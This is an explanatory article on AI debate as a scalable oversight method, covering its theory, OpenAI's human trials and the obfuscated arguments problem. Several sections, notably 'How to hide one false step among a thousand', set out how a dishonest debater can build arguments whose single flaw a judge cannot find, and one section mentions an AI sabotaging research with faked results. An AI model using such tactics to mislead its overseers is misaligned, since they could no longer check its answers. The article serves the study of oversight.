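# The obfuscated arguments problem, and whether AI debate needs more theory or more human experiments

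## What AI debate is and where its researchers disagree

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AIs argue about an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and the verdict serves as the training reward for both. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that is too hard or too long for people to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method at OpenAI, with rules for the game, a theorem about its power and one small experiment.

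Geoffrey Irving came up with debate while working with Paul Christiano, who had already proposed amplification, a scheme that breaks a hard question into easier ones that a model can answer. Irving described debate to Quanta Magazine as a variant of amplification. The language models of early 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so most of the original paper is theoretical.

### Why people cannot simply reward good answers

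A common way to make an AI system behave as people want is to have people rate its behaviour and train it towards what they rate highly. How well this works depends on the task. If a person can demonstrate a task, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, the system can imitate the demonstration. There are also tasks that nobody can demonstrate but anyone can recognise when done. For example, a rater who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one.

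A person can also read some work from end to end and still be unable to grade it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a language model that drafts laws. Misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right. Paying lawyers to go through an entire statute for each training example would be far too expensive, but a rater who skims will reward drafts that look right even if they contain errors.

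One remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws. But the rater may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and may then need help judging the objections to that objection. Irving and colleagues turned this exchange of objections into a game. Both AIs see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

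The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob, the second, proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A full case for either destination would cover beaches, air fares, the weather in February and much else, and the resulting tree of points and counterpoints would be far too large to read. The debate follows a single branch of that tree. If both debaters play well, each steers towards the other's weakest points, so the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot grade a single move by a superhuman program, but can watch two copies of the program finish the game and count the score.

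AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They describe this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and they do not claim to have proved it for human judges.

### A training method

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model, rather than to question a finished one. The debaters are copies of one model playing against itself, as game-playing programs such as AlphaZero do, and training adjusts the model slightly after each verdict. After enough rounds, the model should have learned to open with answers that hold up against the opponent's criticism. A user can then ask a question and take the first answer without running a debate.

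Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that debate provides a training signal that should push a model towards correct answers over many games. A single transcript tells the reader little, because the winner's answer is only as good as the loser's attempt to attack it. People do not have to judge every game, since a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and stand in for them most of the time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a Google DeepMind team that has trained models this way and keeps only the first debater's opening response at deployment.

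The one experiment in the 2018 paper used search programs as debaters rather than trained models. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels of ink picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time. Both debaters could see the whole image and had full access to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games. With four pixels, the judge's unaided accuracy was 48.2% and the honest debater won 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on a rule that the liar must name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

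So two opponents choosing which pixels to reveal can inform a weak judge far better than a random selection does. But this is an easy test of debate, because a revealed pixel cannot be false, the debaters' advantage over the judge was that they saw more of the image, and identifying a digit involves no long chain of reasoning where a debater could hide a mistake.

### Halving a computation

Debate is supposed to be most useful for long chains of reasoning, which it handles by recursion. The AIs dispute a large claim, then one part of it, then a part of that part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the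 second disputes a single call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can look up the version number without having to understand the change.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a plain computation, for which Irving and colleagues give a protocol. Suppose a program runs for 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. Alice claims to know the machine's final state, Bob says her claim is false, and the judge is willing to check one step.

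1. Alice states what the machine's memory held at the midpoint, after step 524,288.
2. Bob names the half that contains the error. If Alice's midpoint is wrong, the error lies in the first half, because the run began from a state everyone accepts and arrived somewhere false. If the midpoint is right, the error lies in the second half, which starts correctly and ends wrongly.
3. That half becomes the new dispute. Alice states its midpoint, Bob chooses again, and so on.

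One round leaves 524,288 steps in dispute, ten rounds leave 1,024, and twenty leave one. The judge carries out that step and checks whether the result matches what Alice said. The debate thus settles a claim about a million steps with twenty midpoints and one check, and a computation twice as long would need just one more round.

The outcome depends on which half Bob chooses in each round, and to choose correctly he has to know whether Alice's midpoint is true. For an ordinary program of a million steps, he can find out by rerunning it. Suppose that he cannot, and that Alice's account contains exactly one bad step, with everything after it following correctly from the mistake. Every stretch without the bad step is then faultless, so if Bob picks the wrong half even once, the judge finds no error and, following the rules, gives the win to Alice. If Bob guesses by coin toss, he catches the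 error about once in a million debates. If he is right 90% of the time in each round, he still catches it in only 12% of debates, and even at 99% he catches it in only 82%.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory of debate, concludes that in recursive debate generally, an honest debater who cannot tell which part of an argument is wrong has to check every part, so debate no longer saves any work. People can build arguments that put an honest opponent in this position. This obstacle is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

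The halving protocol also needs each step to have one correct outcome. If steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is very improbable. Irving and colleagues left that case open.

### What the theorem promises

To measure how much a debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve alone. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. Perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE. So is simulating a physical system for exponentially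 many steps, provided the description of its state stays small.

A judge H working alone on a question q computes H(q) and can settle the problems in P. If an AI supplies a supporting argument x for the judge to check, the answer depends on whether some x makes H(q, x) true, and the judge can settle the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second AI argues against the first, the first needs an x that holds up against every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle the problems in PSPACE.

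By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in the debate produces the right answer. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result already shows that every PSPACE problem can take this alternating form. Halving helps explain why memory is the relevant limit. A machine with s bits of memory has roughly 2^s possible states, so it cannot run for longer than about 2^s steps without repeating itself, and about s rounds of halving reduce a run of that length to one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can decide by reading only part of the transcript, at a number of places that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

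The theorem assumes optimal play, which is a very large assumption because it gives debaters unlimited computing power to find the best move every time. In the halving game, this means Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the complexity results analogies and saying they did not expect real machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also pointed out that their model judge is limited but never makes a mistake, which no human judge can match. As Barnes and Christiano wrote in *Debate update* (2020), researchers hoped for something weaker, that a trained model might represent a problem so cleverly that it could go straight to the faulty part without searching for it. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, because it shows only that the judge's limits need not be the bottleneck and does not consider limits on the debaters.

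Later theorists kept the framework but defined its terms more precisely. They model human judgment as an oracle, which answers any simple yes-or-no question in one step, because nobody can inspect a person's judgment as they could an algorithm's code. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment this way. The debaters may also query the oracle, which represents predicting what a person would say, but only the judge's queries count as human labour.

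The oracle also gives a formal reason for having an opponent. Theorems in complexity theory show that a weak verifier can check the work of a single, far more powerful prover. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that these theorems fail once the work includes calls to an oracle, but a weak verifier can still succeed if two provers compete.

A set of debate rules, or protocol, succeeds if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest debater with a correct answer can win. If the claim is true and Alice plays as the protocol prescribes, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that a debater with a wrong answer can be beaten. If the claim is false and Bob plays as prescribed, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it, and in an error-free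 protocol c is 1 and s is 0. In the halving game, completeness requires Alice to know the true midpoints and soundness requires Bob to recognise false ones. A limit on how much computing these honest strategies may use is a separate condition. The 2018 definition set no such limit, and most of the theory since then has been an attempt to impose one.

### Three views of what is missing

Irving and colleagues ended their paper by calling for better theory, experiments with human judges and machine learning experiments, and researchers now disagree about which of these debate needs most. Some think it lacks the right protocol. Irving, now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that the oversight methods in use would keep working as models grow stronger. Others think debate lacks good studies of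 people judging debates, a case that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) made early. Barnes leans this way. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she was more excited about empirical work than about pure theory, and she wanted informed, well-trained human judges. A third group focuses on training capable models by debate and measuring the results, and its clearest example is Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind. The groups overlap. Irving replied to Barnes that he agreed with her and hoped to see more experiments with human participants, and Brown-Cohen has worked on both the theorems and the training runs.

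## The obfuscated arguments problem

A recursive debate fails if the honest debater cannot tell which part of an argument is wrong. Irving and colleagues knew this in 2018, but it was unclear how often this would happen outside computer programs and number theory. Between mid-2019 and the end of 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debate with human players. They fixed the rules each time a dishonest debater found a way around them, until they encountered a tactic they could not stop with any rule.

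### People in place of AIs

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use the example of a physicist answering a layperson's questions to explain why they use people. If the physicist's pay depends on how good the answers look to the layperson, the physicist has no reason to be careful. Rules that got careful answers out of the physicist might also work for training a model that knows more than its supervisors. If no such rules exist, training the model will probably be hard too.

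In each trial, two people who knew physics well argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team avoided questions the debaters could answer only from observation. They dropped one about slinkies because videos showed what the toy does but nobody on the team could explain why.

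At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, but debates also failed to work reliably with smart, motivated judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. So the team dropped the comparisons and set a stricter target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The team then debated mostly among themselves so that they could change the rules quickly.

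Barnes and Christiano later wrote a screening test for outside judges, because workers from another site, Positly, had been inattentive or poor at critical reasoning. To qualify, a judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side. Trained honest debaters would earn $30 an hour, and judges would have five minutes to decide the final round.

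### Tactics that new rules could stop

Free-text debate made it easy for a dishonest debater to evade questions. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and replied with an unrelated question. Dishonest debaters could also divide a problem in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

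The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Both debaters state their case at the same time, in two to four short claims, and then object to parts of each other's case. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge's verdict on the last and narrowest round decides the debate. Debaters may also dispute whether a set of claims supports the answer, which deals with claims that are true but misleading. In a later version, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will recover those points, while a dishonest one who keeps directing the debate to sound claims will not.

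Short claims brought a new problem, because they are ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it ends up under water, but the water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice together with the air bubble, an increase in displacement would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

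The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of their opponent, saved when the opponent made a statement, about what that statement meant. The copy does not know which step is under attack. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back to the earlier round and replayed it whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

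Disagreements about probabilities needed a separate rule for deciding who wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters expect to score best by stating their true beliefs. Their rule compares the logarithms of the two probabilities. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases where the claim is true but loses about 5.3 points in each of the two where it is false, and ends up more than 8 points behind.

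### The tactic that remained

One early sign of trouble came when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not identify the faulty step.

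A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall. But Barnes and colleagues did not want judges to weigh one large argument against another, because they doubted this would work in fields the judges do not understand. Under their rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so the dishonest side could win with an argument that confused both debaters.

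By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had a general description of such arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and:

- a small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid;
- it has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find a flaw;
- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

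A long honest argument can look just like an obfuscated one. Suppose the conclusion is true, but the argument for it has a great many steps and fails if even a few of them are wrong. The dishonest debater says that it contains mistakes too well hidden to find. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is very probably sound and the other says is very probably not. The judge can rarely distinguish the two arguments by checking a step, because all the steps of the honest argument are correct and so are almost all the steps of the obfuscated one.

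No simple policy works for the judge. If the judge accepts every argument in which no one has found a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, so debate is not sound. Rejecting long arguments just because they might contain an error makes honest debaters lose with correct answers, so debate is not complete.

Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. When mistakes are easy to find, a failed search is good evidence that an argument is sound. But the honest debater may not know whether mistakes of this kind are easy to find, or may know only by intuition, from having seen many similar cases.

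What the trials added to the older theoretical worry was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose.

### A number that nobody can factor

To illustrate the problem, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large, unknown primes. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher factored the smaller RSA-896 in September 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude, but that RSA-2048 is still out of reach for conventional computers. Kovacs (2026) likewise reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2048-bit encryption keys remain secure.

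The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and both debaters know it, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater presents the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X, chosen so that a factor seems about equally likely to lie on either side of it, and argues:

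1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot say which. A debater who could always tell would be able to find the smaller prime by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about a thousand rounds. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* generalises the example to a range cut into many intervals. The dishonest debater claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater has to check every interval to find them. The dishonest debater needs no special knowledge to make the claims.

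The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, claiming that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think this example is too easy to defeat debate in practice. The proof is fairly short, and looking for a mistake in it is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so if nobody finds one, the proof is probably sound. Nobody would expect a debater to find a factor, so failing to identify the interval that contains one is very weak evidence for the dishonest argument. A judge could learn this difference and refuse to accept arguments like the dishonest one. Other cases are less clear-cut, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

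### Arguments about icebergs and trains

In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found cases that were much harder to tell apart. They drew dishonest arguments as trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The wrong answer is at the top of each tree. Below it are subquestions with the dishonest debater's answers, which together are supposed to imply the answer above, and each of these has its own subquestions. A tree is flawed if some answer does not follow from those beneath it, or if a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest alternative. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree it was in. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

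They also drew parts of two trees for honest arguments, which were no tidier. One had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was filled in. The other, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf, a claim simple enough to put to the judge. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one node in particular, because its author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it. To fix that part, the honest debater would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

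In the tree with around 30 nodes, the debaters barely disagreed at the leaves. At most, one gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. These small differences add up in a long argument. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. At 99% per step, it is 74%. A judge who cannot tell 96% from 100% on a single step therefore cannot tell a sound argument of this length from one that is probably wrong.

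Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is obfuscated, such as length, fragility, or a mismatch with the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but honest arguments can have these features too. The mismatch arises because an honest expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and intuition, and has to build a different argument for a judge who does not share them.

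### How to hide one false step among a thousand

To make an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, defending both points with more subclaims chosen in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

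In formal logic it is possible to count the flaws. Let F be the false claim that the debater wants to prove. The expression P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. The debater picks a statement A that seems to both sides as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but which one depends on A. To defend claim 1, the debater picks another fifty-fifty statement, B, and makes two more claims:

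- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend claim 2, the debater does the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The argument now has four leaves. Exactly one of them is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C:

| Case | False leaf | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | 2.1 | C is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
| A true, C false | 2.2 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
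| A false, B true | 1.1 | B is true, but A is false |
| A false, B false | 1.2 | B ⇒ A is true, but A is false |

In the first row, claims 1.1 and 1.2 are both true because they end in A, which is true. Claim 2.2 is true because it starts from 2.1, which is false. If A, B and C are independent, the four cases are equally likely, so each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

The claims take this roundabout form to avoid adding a second flaw to a sound part of the argument. B and B ⇒ A would also prove A, but if A were true and B false, claiming B would add such a flaw. B ⇒ A cannot add a flaw there, because it is true whenever A is.

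The debater can split every leaf again in the same way. A true leaf splits into two true ones, and a false leaf into one true and one false, so each level doubles the number of leaves but still has only one false leaf. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The whole tree would need 1,023 statements like A, B and C, but a debate follows only one branch, so the dishonest debater has to think of only ten.

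An honest debater who guesses at every branch catches the false leaf in about 0.1% of debates. Checking leaves at random raises the chance of finding it only in proportion to the number checked. With 100 checks the chance is just under 10%, and a 90% chance takes 922 checks, which is most of the tree. If a judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false leaf, finding no error in 100 leaves should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only about 53%.

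Random checking would work if the argument could fail only through many errors at once. If 100 of the 1,024 leaves had to be false for the conclusion to be wrong, 50 random checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust only arguments that random checking could refute, meaning those that are small enough to search or that still hold despite a few mistakes.

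The false step can be a wrong count rather than a logical error. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who know the total count of something over a large range but can only estimate the counts for most parts of it. The dishonest debater overstates the total slightly and splits the excess between the two halves of the range, then among the quarters, and so on. Suppose the excess is 64 and the range divides into about a million small intervals that the debaters can count exactly. If the errors end up in 64 different intervals, an honest debater who guesses at every branch reaches one of them about once in 16,000 debates.

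### From NEXP to MA

The 2018 theorem showed that optimal debate could settle the problems in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long. For a question of 100 symbols, it could have 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

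The extension works because cross-examination holds a debater to details too numerous to write down. In the halving game, suppose the machine's memory is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater can then give only a short description of the midpoint. That description fits a huge number of memory states, and the debater can later pick whichever one suits. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a saved copy of its opponent for any single bit of the memory. If the copies answer consistently, they have in effect committed to one exact state, and the halving can continue. Barnes and Christiano took this as a sign that debate might be able to check an argument of any length, as long as a person could follow each step.

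But the NEXP result, like the PSPACE one, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano now believed that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He sends Arthur a single proof of polynomial length, which Arthur checks in polynomial time and may toss coins to do so. If the true answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3. If it is no, he accepts any proof with probability at most 1/3.

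MA is NP with some randomness in the checking, and under plausible assumptions the two classes are equal. The problems in NP are also those a judge can settle with help from a single AI that supplies an argument. So if the debaters are bounded, the second debater adds little of the benefit expected from the theorems.

Barnes explained why on AXRP in 2021. If one wrong step is enough to make an argument fail, and the opponent doesn't know which step is wrong, the opponent can only pick branches at random, which the judge could do alone. She was less certain about arguments where some steps offer alternative routes to the conclusion, so that one can fail without defeating the argument. She called the proofs for the general case "a bit of a headache" and was not sure that the team had got them all right.

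In practice, debate loses knowledge that experts have but cannot spell out. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. An expert's concepts make short arguments possible, but the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience, which cannot be broken down into steps that anyone can check.

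A trained model could have the same difficulty. It may rely on a rule of thumb only because the rule worked throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, it would have to claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data, and let the opponent challenge one of those claims. Barnes pointed out on AXRP that neither debater would remember how the rule did on each part of the data, so neither could tell which half to challenge. She thought this kind of knowledge needed a different method. She and Christiano were considering imitative generalisation, which tries to put what a model has learned from data into a form that people can inspect, but she said they had no version that seemed likely to work.

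Christiano's amplification has a similar problem, because it relies on smaller questions that the model may not be able to answer. When Barnes and Christiano were asked about this in the comments under their post, the reply was that nobody can always tell a good way of splitting a question from a bad one that leads to a wrong answer without working through the whole tree of smaller questions. This problem with amplification mattered more to them than whether debate itself worked. Barnes told AXRP that she and Christiano mostly did not expect to train AI systems by debate. They studied it because it was easier to try out with people than amplification was, and they expected any winning dishonest strategy in debate to correspond to a weakness in amplification.

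### Objections and the strength of the evidence

Readers of the post proposed solutions. One suggested that when the honest debater suspects an argument is obfuscated, the two sides should debate whether it is. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend, such as a feeling from many physics problems that one approach gets messy and another stays clean. They added that an obfuscated argument can succeed without fooling the other expert, as long as the judge sees nothing suspicious and the expert cannot explain what is wrong. Barnes told AXRP that in mechanics she might notice that a complicated argument about forces looked odd where a simpler one about energy would do, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

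Another reader wanted both debaters to write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge could follow. Each could then quote the other's text and point to a contradiction or an unsupported claim. The authors replied that this works and is close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write out in full, which again limits it to problems in MA.

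A later exchange under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was about how common such arguments are. An obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error thinly over many leaves, which one commenter thought might be difficult outside special cases like factoring. The commenter also thought researchers might be able to identify the cases where it is possible. The reply was that mild forms are probably common. For any task of the form "find the best X", a debater can offer the best answer found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can often expose this, but in the factoring example, extra time helps only if there is enough of it to find the factor.

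The human trials cannot show how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano credit four people who took part in many debates and name four contractors, and the debates were almost entirely about physics puzzles. They published example trees and a recipe, but no count of how often obfuscated arguments won. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater already had simpler ways to cause confusion.

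Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can make obfuscated arguments that others cannot tell from honest ones. They had written a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on to other work. She wanted someone to test the claim, but thought that a failure to produce good obfuscated arguments would not be very reassuring, because people do not normally argue this way and might get much better at it if they trained for debate.

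## The case for more theory

Barnes and Christiano stopped one dishonest tactic after another by changing the rules of debate, until they found one that no rule change would stop. A group of researchers around Geoffrey Irving concludes that debate needs better rules, and proofs that those rules work. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind led the work on the protocol the group favours. Jacob Pfau worked with Irving on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In June 2026 both helped to found Resolution, first named Sequent, which is pursuing debate as one of several theoretical approaches. Its first funder, Coefficient Giving, is granting it $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

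### What tests on checkable tasks leave open

AI companies already have an approach to work they cannot check, which Pfau (2025) called business as usual in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. They train a model on tasks whose results they can check, use it on tasks whose results they can't, and hope the model still does well. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, were already disagreeing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model with enough training on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving objects that none of the evidence comes from models beyond human level, where behaviour could change suddenly.

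Irving gives the example of a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength. It learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model that trains against a weak judge could fail in the same way. During the development of AlphaGo, some versions looked superhuman against copies of themselves but then lost to a person, so the team made changes and trained again. Irving argues that developers can discover through testing that a model performs badly, but may not get a second try with a dangerous one. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should also generalise better. Irving thought they might, but said companies were relying too heavily on this.

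Experiments on debate have the same limitation. One common design, called sandwiching, measures whether a non-expert working with a model can match an expert. UK AISI said in its May 2025 research agenda that tasks people can check may be unusually easy for oversight methods, in which case the tests would miss the failures. Irving adds that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can trade dozens or hundreds of points over several hours. He gave no figures, and the limit may not last, but for now debates between models are probably too short to contain the long arguments in which Barnes's debaters could hide a flaw.

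Theory can still be unreliable, because a theorem about superhuman debaters also rests on guesses about them. But the theorist has to state those guesses as assumptions, which other people can then challenge.

### A guarantee about the game

Pfau places the theorists' goal between pure experiment and full verification, which would mean proving that a given model obeys a specification on every input. The theorists want to prove that, in the debate game, both debaters will be honest once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its policy. Experiments would then have to show that training had reached that equilibrium. Resolution calls such a result an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably rare if training time, data and other resources are large enough.

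A proof of this kind could apply to stronger systems because it concerns what the game rewards. A debater of any strength that seeks the highest reward would have the same reason to be honest.

By the same reasoning, better judging cannot fix a game that rewards obfuscated arguments. In the logical tree from the previous section, ten times as many judges can check only ten times as many leaves, even if they never make a mistake. The dishonest debater can outpace them by adding four levels to the tree, which takes four more statements and multiplies the leaves by 16. UK AISI therefore wrote that, as things stood, theory gave reason to expect debate would not converge to honesty. Irving thinks every other scalable oversight method could run into the same problem.

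The history of the problem counts partly against the theorists, though. Irving acknowledges that experiments revealed the problem, and that a mathematical model of it was easy to write down afterwards.

The theorists also expect proofs to reduce the number of experiments needed. There are a great many possible rules for debate, and if a proof shows that one set fails, nobody has to train a model to test it. Resolution's founders estimate that one proof can replace a thousand experiments, and that even a "pseudo-proof" can replace hundreds, but nobody has measured this.

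### The 2025 safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to find out which pieces were missing. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI doing research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

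Their argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which each plays about as well as it could.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays small during use, because the debates and the training continue.
4. With so few errors, the system cannot cause a disaster in this setting.

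Nobody can test the second claim against known answers, because debate is meant for questions where people don't have them. Buhl and colleagues instead use an imaginary process called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and puts every branch to a simulated human judge. M would take far too much computation to run, but they suppose that it would usually reach the truth. The protocol then has to give the same answers as M with a feasible amount of computation, and the safety case would include a proof that it does.

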